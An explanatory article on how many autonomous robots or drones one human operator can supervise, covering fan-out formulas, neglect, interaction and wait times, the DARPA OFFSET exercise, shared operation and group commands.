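# How many autonomous machines one person can command: workload, training and interface design in robot and drone swarms

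## What it means for one person to command many machines

Robots and drones that work in groups usually have a human operator, who sets their goals, monitors their progress and steps in when something goes wrong. Anyone who wants to use these machines in large numbers needs to know how many one operator can handle. Julie Adams, a roboticist who has studied this question for many years, said in *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, an Oregon State University podcast interview, that delivery companies would like one person to be responsible for a hundred drones or more. Armed forces want something similar. According to *Commanding the Swarm* (2015), a short commentary from the American defence think tank CNAS, having one person control several vehicles adds combat power without adding personnel.

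Nobody has found a number that fits every case, and there probably isn't one. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, consider it impractical to define a universal manageable swarm size because the limit changes with the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour. Evidence on large groups is also thin. Miller, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Human Factors Issues and Challenges In Research on ‘Many-Agent’ Control Applications*, described real-world work with fifty or more machines as especially understudied, when many organisations were already rushing to deploy them. Existing claims are hard to compare because "command" and "how many" vary in meaning.

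### From steering one drone to ordering a swarm

In November 2021, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the American military's research agency, held the last exercise of its OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) program in a US Army training town at Fort Campbell. The town has about forty buildings of one to five storeys, packed into an area of roughly 350 by 285 metres, with power lines along the road. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) describes the town and how one of the two teams at the exercise searched it with small drones and small wheeled robots.

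The simplest way to search is teleoperation, in which a person steers one machine directly and continuously from a distance. The pilot watches the drone's camera picture while flying it around the first house, steers it past the power line and moves on to the next house. Looking away for long risks a crash. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich class teleoperation with driving a car, as a task that takes nearly all of a person's attention. Each drone therefore needs its own pilot.

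Now suppose the ground robots can do a little by themselves. Olsen and Goodrich describe a very basic robot that accepts a compass direction, and perhaps a distance, then drives until it has gone far enough or meets an obstacle. The operator can send one such robot down the main street, send another towards the school, then return to the first, which has stopped behind a parked car. This is supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for machines that act on their own, watches them and steps in when needed.

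Much of the operator's work is now deciding which machine to attend to next. In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) studied a setup in which the operator chooses one robot from a fleet and teleoperates it for a while. They automated the choice with software that learned from people's choices among a few robots to predict which robot the same people would choose from a larger fleet if they could monitor all of it.

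With sixty drones over the town, picking them one at a time is a great deal of work, even with a good method. The next step is to give orders to a swarm, a group of robots that coordinate with one another and can take orders as a group. The operator selects a building and orders a survey of it. In the system that Brown and Adams describe, this order needs five drones, so twelve such orders employ all sixty. Four of the five have forward-facing cameras for the walls, and one has a downward-facing camera for the roof. Software chooses free drones that carry the right cameras and are closest to the building, a function known as automatic allocation. Each drone climbs to between 25 and 50 metres, plans its own route, flies over the rooftops, descends to perhaps five metres above the ground to inspect its side of the building, and then returns to its launch spot.

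A ready-made group behaviour of this sort is known as a tactic. Adams calls it a play and compares the operator to a quarterback, who picks a play and makes small adjustments for the weather and the defence. In *One-Control Many*, Sandia National Laboratories describes a similar approach in its own control system, where the operator asks for a camera on a target instead of telling the robot to drive ten metres north-east and turn around.

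An operator who gives orders to the group still has work to do on single machines. Drones get stuck when another drone or a building leaves them no clear route. They try to find a way out themselves, but the operator can also move a drone to a slightly different altitude, cancel its task or send it home. So an operator may launch sixty drones with a few actions and then spend several minutes on three of them.

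### The operator's time and attention

How much a robot demands of its operator depends on two lengths of time. Neglect time is how long the robot can be left alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. For the robot on the main street, it lasts from the operator's order until the parked car stops the robot, and more obstacles would make it shorter. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to bring the robot back to acceptable performance, which includes finding it on the map, seeing why it stopped, choosing a new route and entering it. Olsen and Goodrich, who prefer the term "interaction effort", argue that in most situations the thinking takes more effort than handling the controls.

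Long neglect times and short interaction times leave the operator free to attend to other robots. Fan-out is the number of robots one operator can control effectively at once. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* treats the robots as leverage on the user's attention, because one person gets more done when each robot needs only part of it.

Neglect time depends on the operator as well as the machine. In experiments, Olsen and Goodrich noticed that people often stepped in before the robot had detected any problem, for instance because they could see it was wandering into a dead end. They also point out that someone who distrusts a robot will intervene much sooner, which shortens its neglect time.

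Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person's mental, sensory and physical capacity. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) divides it into thinking, seeing, hearing, speaking and physical effort. The division matters because a person can have little to decide and still be busy. For example, an operator waiting for drones to reach their buildings may be checking by radio that everyone has left the launch area. Whether extra workload harms performance depends on how much spare capacity the person has and on whether the tasks compete, as two tasks do when both need the eyes. Performance tends to fall when workload is too high (overload) or too low (underload). An underloaded operator may stop paying close attention and fail to notice when a drone needs help.

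Situation awareness, the last of the basic terms, means knowing what the machines are doing, why, and what is likely to happen next. Say a drone leaves the school and heads back to the launch area. It may have finished the survey, its battery may be low, or something may have disabled its equipment. The map shows the same moving dot in all three cases, but each calls for a different response. Situation awareness can be poor even when workload is light, for example when a building blocks a drone's radio signal and the screen keeps showing its last known position.

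### What "one operator, N drones" leaves open

The number of drones in such a claim can refer to several different things. The two papers on the exercise give enough detail to separate most of them for the team in the example.

| What N counts | Figure for this team |
|---|---|
| Real vehicles planned for the final exercise | 250 |
| Real vehicles the team owned | 183 |
| Real vehicles in the launch area on 16 November | 91 |
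| Different real vehicles launched in the first 35 minutes | 74 |
| Different vehicles launched, after the team added 30 simulated ones | 103 |
| Vehicles active at the same moment | Changed throughout the shift |
| Vehicles whose state the operator understood | No figure |

The count of 74 includes drones that flew, came back and flew again, and the 74 were not necessarily all in the air at once. Adams and colleagues recorded vehicles that had a task separately from vehicles that were active, since a real vehicle can receive an order and fail to carry it out. The active number fell steeply within minutes on 16 November because mock enemies and explosives disabled many vehicles early in the exercise. For the last row, the researchers measured the operators' workload, stress and fatigue. These measurements are useful, but they don't show how many of the vehicles an operator could have accounted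 for if asked.

Public descriptions tend to give one figure and omit the others. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, a news item from September 2024, gives the figure as "up to 250 autonomous vehicles simultaneously". In the technical papers, this most obviously matches the fleet the team had planned, which was larger than the fleet of real vehicles it ever owned. In *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), the other OFFSET team asked about "150+ autonomous vehicles" under a single operator. Comparing 100, 150 and 250 reveals little about people unless all three figures count the same thing.

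Counting the people who command a swarm takes as much care as counting its machines. In the OFFSET exercises, a single operator, called the swarm commander, gave the swarm all its orders, except during one shift on 18 November. Each team had half of the town in that shift, and the first team, which put 140 real vehicles in the launch area, divided its half between two commanders. A crew supported the commander. Safety spotters watched the vehicles in the field, someone else ran the software that passed on the orders, and people repeatedly changed the batteries of drones that flew for 10 to 20 minutes on a charge. A "mobile medic" walked through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to revive drones that the mock enemies had disabled. Team members prepared the mission plans beforehand, and during a shift a colleague could tell the commander which building to survey.

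Evidence that one person can command a hundred drones does not show that one person is enough to run them. An organisation hoping to save on staff needs evidence of the latter.

### Launching, knowing and correcting

Two studies that count machines in the same way may still test different abilities. An operator has to launch a group, know its state, and correct it in time when something goes wrong. The OFFSET exercise, in which one commander could direct about a hundred real and simulated vehicles, includes a clear example of each ability.

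On 16 November the commander loaded the mission plan at 10:00 and launched a volley of vehicles within seconds. The team had made most of the decisions in advance, so a larger volley required few additional actions from the commander.

Tracking the vehicles' status was harder. Between 10:43 and 10:46, the same commander was trying to work out how many were still active, how many the mock enemies had disabled and how many drones needed fresh batteries. This was the shift's longest unbroken stretch of estimated overload, at three minutes and thirty-five seconds.

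A day later, the commander had trouble correcting a plan in the strongest gusts the team had ever flown in. The commander launched the plan at 13:31, and drones of one older model began falling almost at once. Colleagues asked for those drones to come back, but the interface was not receiving telemetry, the vehicles' position and status reports, and the commander could not issue orders without it. The commander began trying to recall the drones at 13:37.

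These are single incidents, and broken communications caused much of the delay in the last one. Still, there is a general reason to expect the three abilities to have different limits. With a plan written beforehand, an operator can launch twenty or eighty drones with the same command. Knowing their state takes more effort with every drone added, unless the display summarises the group well. The operator also has to correct a problem before the drone hits the ground or a wall, however busy they are.

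An operator can sometimes correct a group without understanding it, by ordering every drone home. This is a sensible fallback, but it abandons the search and can be hazardous. In simulations of the same town, Brown and Adams found that drones got in each other's way more often when many returned to the launch area at about the same time.

### Why the number matters for safety

People who build or study autonomous machines often offer human oversight as the safeguard. Hunt and colleagues note that safety-critical uses of swarms typically require a person for supervision, ethical judgement and high-level control. Adams says humans will always have to be in the loop, partly for safety and partly to check that the system is doing the right thing. Hunt, Ryan and colleagues (2023) describe operators who can overrule a swarm's decisions during a search and rescue in *Demonstrating Performance Benefits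 of Human-Swarm Teaming*. Sandia goes further and states that the operator of its system "is in control at all times".

Whether such an assurance holds depends on how much time and information the operator has. Suppose a drone comes down beside a house in the town just as a child runs out of the door. To prevent an injury, the operator has to learn that something is wrong, identify the drone, decide what to do and send an order that arrives before the drone reaches the child. A pilot steering only that drone is already watching its camera picture. An operator who checked sixty drones in turn for five seconds each would see the same drone once every five minutes.

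In practice, an operator commanding sixty drones relies on summaries, alerts and the drones' own ability to avoid people and obstacles, because it would not be sensible to watch each drone in turn. Oversight is only as good as those aids, so an operator with full authority to stop any drone may still learn of a danger too late to act.

The number of machines one person can safely command also depends on how many fail at once. An operator may cope well with a hundred drones that fail one at a time, several minutes apart, but be unable to help most of the affected drones when a gust of wind or a lost radio link disrupts twenty together.

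## Calculating how many robots one operator can attend to

A rough estimate of fan-out needs only neglect time (NT) and interaction time (IT). Suppose each robot can run for 180 seconds before its performance falls below the acceptable level, and the operator then needs 20 seconds to put it right. After dealing with one robot, the operator has 180 seconds until it needs help again, which is enough time to deal with nine others. Then it is the first robot's turn again. A team of ten therefore keeps the operator fully occupied, and an eleventh robot would make all the others late. The general formula is

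fan-out = NT/IT + 1

where NT/IT is the number of other robots that fit into one neglect time, and the 1 is the robot the operator started with. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, explain the formula in this way. Olsen and Goodrich get the same result by working out what share of the operator's time one robot takes up, which is IT/(IT + NT). In the example that is 20 seconds in every 200, or a tenth, so ten robots take up all of it.

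Rearranging the formula gives the neglect time that a team of a given size requires. If an operator spends 20 seconds on each of 100 robots, each robot has to run unattended for 1,980 seconds, or 33 minutes, while the operator attends to the other 99. That is longer than the OFFSET drones could fly on one charge, so no operator could have kept 100 of them flying by attending to each in turn.

### Measuring the times

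Neglect time is hard to measure. Olsen and Wood first tried to measure it without an operator, by placing a simulated robot at a random point in a maze, giving it a random goal and timing it until it arrived or got stuck. The measured times were consistently longer than the periods for which people left the robots alone. Videotapes showed that people stepped in early and also set the robots short trips that looked safe.

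Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time (AT), which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Their formula is

fan-out = AT/IT

AT/IT gives the same answer as the basic formula only if the robot stays active while the operator attends to it. Olsen and Wood write AT = O × IT + NT, where O is the share of the interaction time during which the robot is active. A car is nearly always moving while its driver steers, so O is about 1 and AT/IT is about NT/IT + 1, as in the basic formula. A factory robot stands idle while someone sets it up, so O is 0 and AT/IT is one lower. In the example, nine robots would be working at any moment while the tenth stood idle receiving instructions.

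To measure fan-out, Olsen and Wood gave each person 18 simulated robots, more than anyone could use, and counted at regular intervals how many were active. They could not time the interactions because most of an interaction is thinking, and only the command at the end can be observed. So they calculated interaction time as activity time (AT) divided by the measured fan-out, and called the result "interaction effort" to avoid claiming it was an exact time.

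An experiment tested the formula with three types of robot. The simple type drove straight at its goal until something blocked it, the bouncing type tried to work its way past obstacles, and the planning type plotted a path around any obstacle within range of its sensors. All three had identical controls, so interaction effort should have been the same for each if the formula was right. Eight people competed in each set of races.

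| Robot type | Maze area with obstacles | Average fan-out | Average activity time | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 35% | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
| Bouncing | 35% | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| Planning | 35% | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |
| Simple | 22% | 1.84 | 4.99 | 2.88 |
| Bouncing | 22% | 3.36 | 11.36 | 3.38 |
| Planning | 22% | 9.09 | 24.18 | 2.69 |

Fan-out varied sixfold, while interaction effort changed little and the differences in effort were not statistically significant. Some of this agreement follows from arithmetic. The average number of robots in motion equals the rate at which the operator starts them multiplied by how long each one runs, so dividing activity time by fan-out gives roughly the average time between commands. The experiment therefore showed that people issued commands at much the same pace whichever robots they had. At a steady pace, doubling how long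 each robot runs roughly doubles the number one person can keep moving.

A smaller display that forced people to scroll around the maze raised interaction effort by 25% to 46%. When Olsen and Wood slowed the bouncing robots down, people kept more of them active, but the effort per robot also rose, from 2.51 at one of the fastest speeds to 3.51 at the slowest. Olsen and Wood put this down to the extra work of monitoring more robots and switching between them. If they are right, interaction time grows with team size, and a formula that holds it constant will overestimate how many robots one person can handle when teams are large.

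Motivation also affected fan-out. In early trials, some of the paid volunteers made little effort, and their fan-out was low even though the videotapes showed that they could easily have done better. When Olsen and Wood turned the trials into races with cash prizes, fan-out became much higher and more uniform. Measured fan-out therefore depends partly on how hard people are working, and few operators will work at racing pace for a whole shift.

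### Adding the time robots spend waiting

The formulas so far give each robot attention the moment it needs it. In practice there is also wait time (WT), when a robot needs attention and does not get it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected the basic formula to

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

Cummings and Mitchell describe three kinds of waiting. A drone waits during an interaction while the operator works out what is wrong and what to do about it, and they count this wait as part of IT. It waits in a queue when the operator is busy with another drone. It also waits when the operator has lost situation awareness and doesn't realise that it needs help. WT in the formula is the sum of the last two.

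In one experiment, twelve people, most of them with flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. The drones followed planned routes, and the operators changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Each person used one of four planning displays, which ranged from a plain table to a version that armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

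The timings came from records of mouse clicks. Interaction waiting, measured from when the operator selected a drone that needed help to when they gave the order that fixed the problem, averaged 81.5 seconds. Queueing averaged 35 seconds. Waiting from lost situation awareness averaged 264 seconds and made up 63% of all waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. Cummings and Mitchell counted waiting as this type whenever a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing, for instance when someone forgot to fire at a target and left the drone circling. An operator who was thinking without touching the mouse could have been counted as unaware, so the figure may be somewhat too high.

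Including waiting time lowered the predicted limits on how many drones one person could control by 36% with the most automated display and by up to 67% with the others. Unnoticed waiting was longest with a display that highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes. Operators became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and neglected the drones. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that these operators were not effectively controlling even the four drones they had.

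These percentages come from a simulation that ran several times faster than real time, with three people per display and always four drones. They are good evidence that waiting matters, but a poor guide to how much it would matter in the field.

In the example from the start of the section, 25 seconds of waiting halves the team.

| NT (seconds) | IT (seconds) | WT (seconds) | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
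| 180 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| 180 | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| 180 | 10 | 0 | 19 |
| 180 | 10 | 25 | About 6 |
| 1,980 (33 minutes) | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| 4,455 (74 minutes) | 20 | 25 | 100 |

An interface that halves interaction time raises the estimate from 10 robots to 19 if there is no waiting, but only from 5 to about 6 if there are 25 seconds of waiting. Once the controls are quick, a designer would do better to help the operator notice which robot is in trouble.

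The corrected formula counts some time twice when drones queue for the operator's attention. While one drone waits in a queue, the operator is working on another, and the formula already includes that work as the other drone's interaction time. It should therefore underestimate how many drones one operator can handle wherever queues are long. Time a drone spends waiting unnoticed isn't counted twice, because the operator was free and could have used that time.

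### Checking the formulas against a known limit

*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) checked several of these methods against an observed limit. Twelve people directed two, four, six or eight simulated robots to fetch objects from a maze within eight minutes, and any robot still inside at the end was lost. Overall, people did best with between four and six robots. Crandall and Cummings then used the timings from each team size separately to calculate the limit each method would have predicted.

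The basic formula gave a different limit for each team size. Timings from sessions with six or eight robots put the limit in the right range, but timings from smaller teams put it too low because neglect times were shorter. People with only two robots had little to do, so they micromanaged, changing a robot's route whenever it seemed to behave oddly. People with eight left each robot alone until it reached its goal, and also sent robots deeper into the maze, which took longer. The formula therefore predicts team size from neglect time, which itself depends on team size.

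Interaction time was only about two seconds shorter with eight robots than with two, although Olsen and Wood had expected it to grow.

Adding wait time produced steadier predictions, but all of them were below the observed limit, possibly partly because queues were double-counted. Counting active robots, as Olsen and Wood had done, gave a reasonable answer of about four from the eight-robot sessions, but this method fails when people have fewer robots than they could handle. A more elaborate method from Crandall and colleagues considers how well the robots perform as well as how long they run. It predicted a limit of five from the six-robot sessions and three from all the others. None of the four methods consistently predicted the right range.

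### Is fan-out a ceiling or a floor?

When several robots need help, attending to them in a good order can let one operator handle a larger team. For mixed teams, Crandall and colleagues suggest checking whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. Suppose five robots can each run unattended for 180 seconds and a sixth for only 60, and each needs 20 seconds of attention. The sixth robot fails the check because attending to the other five takes 100 seconds. But an operator who returned to it after every two or three other robots could keep all six running.

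In the Carnegie Mellon University master's thesis *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, Mau (2007) proposed a scheduling method that orders tasks so that robots can return to working on their own sooner. In a simulated survey, robots covered ground much faster under this method than when the operator served them in order of arrival. Mau also found, through mathematical analysis and simulation, that the largest team a person can manage is always equal to or greater than fan-out.

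*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. The researchers tested a new model of fan-out against the two most common ones and found that both older models overestimate the fan-out people achieve. In their account, the robots' ability sets an upper limit, and operators usually fall short of it.

The two results are partly about different things. Mau calculated how large a team could be by treating the operator as a resource that a scheduling algorithm allocates. The basic formula uses average times, but real times vary. When every robot is running well, the operator has nothing to do and could handle an extra robot. At busier moments, that extra robot lengthens the queue. Whether the larger team counts as manageable depends on how much waiting is acceptable.

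Perkins and colleagues studied the fan-out that people actually achieve and why it falls short of its potential. They argue that neglect time covers both how long a robot can work by itself and how long the operator believes it can, and their model separates the two. The larger the difference between them, the further actual fan-out falls short.

An operator who underestimates or overestimates how long a robot can run unattended gets less work from the team. In the earlier example, a robot can run for 180 seconds and each visit takes 20, so one operator can attend to ten robots. If the operator believes a robot can run for only 80 seconds, they return too early and can attend to only five. If they believe it can run for 280 seconds, each of the ten robots stands idle for 100 seconds out of every 300, so on average only six or seven are working.

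An operator's belief about how long a robot will work without help is hard to observe. *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes an escape room game built to make players state it. The player sends robots to collect keys and open locks before time runs out, and during each interaction estimates how long the robot will work without help. Afterwards, the player can't watch the robots continuously and sees only projected paths and countdown timers based on those estimates. The program records how many robots are active each second. A later version adds obstacles, other traffic and robots that plan their own routes. If a player interrupts a robot in this version, the program uses the robot's remaining path to estimate how much longer it could have continued.

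*Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) reports a follow-up study in a different, less predictable setting, where the new model was again more accurate than two older ones. Perkins's doctoral dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), reports the same pattern across three experiments and extends the model to group commands. All of this work comes from one research group, so it would be good to see others repeat it.

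Fan-out is safer as an upper limit on how many robots to give a real person. Mau's result depends on good scheduling, and people get worse at scheduling as the team grows. Crandall and Cummings estimated how often their participants attended to the robot that most needed it, and the share fell with each increase in team size. Software that recommends the next robot might recover some of the loss, but such advice can also backfire, as it did with the operators who neglected their drones to perfect a schedule.

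The method of measurement also explains why the basic formula gave estimates that were too high in some studies and too low in others. Olsen and Wood measured neglect times that were too long when they timed robots with no operator present. Crandall and Cummings measured short neglect times when they timed people who had few robots and plenty of time to give them extra attention.

### When robots interfere, fail together or have to meet a higher standard

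The basic formula applies to independent robots, which Crandall and colleagues define as robots that can't do each other's jobs and don't affect each other's performance. To test how much independence matters, they measured 13 people working with one type of robot at a time, predicted how long a team of three robots would take to find nine goals, and then had 24 other people manage such teams.

The predictions were mostly close, but in the more complex mazes, people whose teams were mainly robots that needed an instruction at every junction finished much sooner than predicted. Because any robot could collect any goal, they spread the robots out, waited for a goal to appear near one of them, and ignored the rest. Dependence between the robots helped the operator here, but it can just as easily do harm, as when drones returning to a launch area block one another.

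The formula also uses averages, as if robots needed help at even intervals. Nickerson and Skiena (2005), in *Attention and Communication*, consider self-driving cars that need a remote driver whenever they go round a traffic circle. One person can drive only one car at a time. If 30% of the route consists of traffic circles, the simple calculation gives a fan-out of 3.3. Nickerson and Skiena simulated cars that started far enough apart that no two would ever need the driver at once. The wider spacing delayed the cars. The effective fan-out, which accounts for this delay, was 2.8 when the cars took different routes and 2.3 when they all took the same one.

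Even this depends on the cars keeping their distance. If traffic slows the leading car or speeds up the one behind, both may reach traffic circles at the same time, and Nickerson and Skiena conclude that the cars should then go one at a time. The operator has more leeway if the cars can pull over and wait.

Operators can't schedule emergencies, so several vehicles may need help at once, even when an operator could have time to spare on average. Nickerson and Skiena cite an experiment in which remote-driving interventions took an average of 161 seconds. If four cars needed help at the same moment, the last would wait more than eight minutes for the operator.

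Every estimate of fan-out also depends on what level of performance counts as acceptable. Crandall and colleagues show this with measurements from 40 students driving simulated robots. After 30 seconds without attention, robots following a list of waypoints were still working at about 40% of capacity, while robots that took one instruction per junction were at or near zero. With a threshold of 30% of capacity, the waypoint robots would have a neglect time of more than 30 seconds, but a threshold of 60% would give them a shorter neglect time and therefore a different fan-out.

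This makes a published fan-out hard to interpret without its threshold. A low threshold may be reasonable for a slow search of an empty field, where a robot that stops for a minute only loses a minute of searching. It would be a bad choice for a drone descending towards a street with people on it, because the operator may have only a few seconds to act on a fault.

### Sharing the robots among several operators

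Adding a second operator is an obvious remedy when one operator has too many robots. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo compared 16 people working alone with 16 pairs, made up of nine married couples and seven pairs of friends. Each individual or pair used six robots to search a simulated site for bombs. Half of the individuals and pairs also had eight mine-sweeping robots, which needed less guidance. Both members of a pair saw the same map, could message each other, and could command any robot.

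Each member of a pair controlled at least 35% fewer robots than someone working alone. In the bombs-only task, people in pairs averaged 2.19 active robots each, compared with 3.47 for people working alone. A pair found about seven bombs in 20 minutes, while a lone operator found five.

The second operator made far less difference to the number of mines found, with pairs averaging 30.5 and lone operators 28. Whetten and colleagues explain that most mines were near the entrances to buildings, so operators soon found the easy ones, and the rest were harder to find and less important.

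Operators working in pairs were much better off, however. In the task with both bombs and mines, they reported 27% less time pressure and 36% less mental activity than people working alone. They also answered 42% more of the questions that a simulated commander sent them. Three-quarters of the people working alone thought they had been unsuccessful or somewhat unsuccessful, whereas nearly 69% of those in pairs rated their success as at least satisfactory.

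Nobody assigned roles within the pairs, but in many of them one person took charge of the mine-sweepers and the other searched the buildings. The more unevenly a pair divided the mine-sweepers, the more mines it found (a correlation of 0.89), but there was no such pattern for the bombs. With so few pairs, the correlation doesn't prove that specialising caused the better results, though one person following all the mine-sweepers would plausibly avoid sending two of them over the same ground.

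Nickerson and Skiena suggest a different division of labour, modelled on a call centre. One supervisor watches many vehicles, hands any vehicle in difficulty to the next free person in a pool of operators, and goes on watching the rest. A pool also handles bursts of problems better, as long as the vehicles don't all fail at once and the operators aren't already busy.

Either arrangement leaves operators with spare time, which the basic formula counts as waste. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. In the ten-robot example, a 70% cap would limit the operator to seven robots.

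Whetten and colleagues used a computer simulation to estimate the value of the spare time. Two operators with five robots each got more done than one operator with ten, even after the researchers subtracted 20% for communication overhead. The advantage came from attending to robots early, before their performance had fallen to the minimum. Its size in practice would depend on the robots. Extra attention would help a search robot that slowly drifts off course, but would do little for a drone already flying its planned route correctly.

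## Giving orders to a group instead of to each robot

Fan-out formulas assume that an operator attends to robots one at a time, so each extra robot takes more of the operator's time. A group order, such as drawing a box on a map and telling the drones to search it, takes the same effort to give to eighty drones as to eight. The number of robots one person can command then depends on how much of the job one order covers and how much the operator still has to do robot by robot.

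### How effort grows with the size of the group

In *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, Sycara and Lewis use "command complexity" to describe how an operator's effort grows with the number of robots, n. The term is based on computer science, where an algorithm's complexity describes how its running time grows with the size of the problem.

With O(1) control, the operator's effort stays the same however many robots there are, as when the operator marks an area on a map for drones to search. With O(n) control, effort grows in proportion to the number of robots, as when the operator sets waypoints (points to fly through) for each drone separately. With O(>n) control, effort grows faster than the number of robots, because what one robot does changes what the others need to do. In a synchronised attack, for example, the operator has to coordinate the drones' waypoints, and if one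 drone has to go round an obstacle, the others need new timings too.

The times these three tasks take diverge quickly as drones are added. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose marking an area takes 20 seconds, setting waypoints takes 20 seconds per drone, and a synchronised attack takes another 10 seconds for every pair of drones whose timing the operator has to match.

| Drones | Mark one search area | Set waypoints for each drone | Set waypoints and match every pair |
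|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 seconds | 40 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 5 | 20 seconds | 100 seconds | 200 seconds |
| 10 | 20 seconds | 200 seconds | 650 seconds |
| 20 | 20 seconds | 400 seconds | 2,300 seconds |

A sensible operator would avoid spending 38 minutes matching pairs by choosing one arrival time and scheduling each drone to meet it, which would bring the task back to O(n). But some tasks have no such shortcut. When two robots push a box, pushing one corner turns the box, so the operator has to push the other corner with the second robot and then return to the first.

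Fourteen people used two simulated robots to push a box, and none of them could also do a simple matching task while steering the robots directly. They had some free time when they could give both robots waypoints, because the robots could then move at the same time. Two different robots took more attention to control than two identical ones, probably because their unequal pushes kept turning the box.

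Sycara and Lewis think control is likely to be extremely difficult, even for small groups, when the operator's workload grows faster than the number of robots, or O(>n). They are more hopeful about work that grows in proportion to the number of robots, or O(n), such as approving targets or identifying victims, because several operators can share it.

The scheme describes how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots, not how much effort an order takes. A group order that takes five minutes to prepare, however many robots receive it, is O(1), but with four robots it would be quicker to spend 30 seconds on each. The growth curves are a hypothesis, and they cover only the effort of commanding the robots, not of keeping track of their state.

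### How software carries out a tactic

When an operator uses a tactic to have a building surveyed, software chooses the drones and each drone plans its own route, so the operator's effort stays about the same however many drones take part. The operator handles any problems that neither the software nor the drones can solve.

Allocation software usually compares possible choices using a score called an objective function. Suppose the software scores each free drone by adding its distance from the building in metres to w times the percentage of its battery already used, then gives the job to the drone with the lowest score. Drone A is 100 metres away and has used 70% of its battery. Drone B is 200 metres away and has used 10%. If w is 1, A scores 170 and B scores 210, so A goes. If w is 2, A scores 240 and B scores 220, so B goes.

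The best value of w depends on the mission. A short, urgent survey favours the nearer drone, and a long one favours the drone with the fuller battery. Designers typically choose the variables and fix the weights in advance, as Clare, Cummings and colleagues point out in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*. When these researchers let operators set the planner's objectives during the mission, the main benefit was less work for the operators, who intervened less often, while mission performance did not differ significantly.

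Automated planners are faster than people at planning paths and allocating resources under time pressure, according to Cummings, How and colleagues in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, but they can fail in situations their designers didn't anticipate. In a simulated mission to search for, track and neutralise targets, human guidance improved performance by up to 50%, but it did not significantly improve performance on tasks that needed precise, rapid calculations. It therefore makes sense for the operator to decide which buildings matter most and for software to decide which drones go to which buildings.

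An operator can also spend too much time on the planner. In one experiment, people could adjust how often software prompted them to look at a new plan, and most did. But the starting rate influenced the rates they chose later, and a higher starting rate led to significantly worse performance. An allocation system that keeps finding slightly better plans may therefore take more of the operator's attention than the improvements justify.

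### What comes back to the operator

Sometimes the software can't find the vehicles a tactic needs. Suppose an operator has fifty drones with forward-facing cameras and ten with downward-facing ones, and surveying a building takes four of the first and one of the second, as in OFFSET. Ten surveys use all the downward-facing cameras and leave ten other drones idle. To survey an eleventh building, the operator has to wait, skip the roof, or cancel another task. Software can list these options, but choosing between them requires knowing why the roof matters.

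An operator can send five drones to survey a building with one order. If one of them gets stuck, the operator has to deal with that drone individually and decide whether to move it, replace it or leave its side of the building unsurveyed.

Lost communication can split a group that the operator thinks of as a single unit. Suppose an operator orders sixty drones to leave an area and six miss the order. The operator has to find out which six missed it, and whether they are still following their previous order, flying home by themselves or on the ground. Repeating the order to the whole group is easy but won't help if the six are still out of contact.

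Some work grows with the number of drones even when nothing goes wrong, and giving orders to the whole group doesn't reduce it. If every drone returns a picture and a person has to decide whether it shows a target, twice as many drones means twice as many pictures to check.

The number of vehicles one operator can command by group order is limited by how many still need individual help afterward. For example, an operator who spends 30 seconds of a ten-minute period on a group order has 570 seconds left to help individual vehicles. If each vehicle that needs help takes 40 seconds, the operator can help at most 14.

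| Work that comes back | Average time per vehicle | Vehicles that fill the ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of vehicles need help | 2 seconds | 285 |
| 20% of vehicles need help | 8 seconds | 71 |
| 5% need help, and every vehicle sends a picture that takes 20 seconds to check | 22 seconds | 25 |

If the operator instead had to give each vehicle its own 30-second order, and 5% needed help, eighteen vehicles would fill the ten minutes. A group order therefore helps greatly when vehicles are reliable and need no individual decisions, but only modestly when someone has to check every picture. These vehicle counts are upper limits because the calculation ignores waiting and assumes that problems arrive one at a time.

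The order in which the operator handles problems matters. In simulated search-and-rescue missions, Sycara and Lewis had robots report their own faults. When all the faults took equally long to fix, people did better with the full list of requests than when they saw only the oldest one. A second experiment used four kinds of fault with different repair times. When shown the quickest repair first, people made fewer false identifications of victims than when shown the oldest request first, and missed fewer victims than when given the full list.

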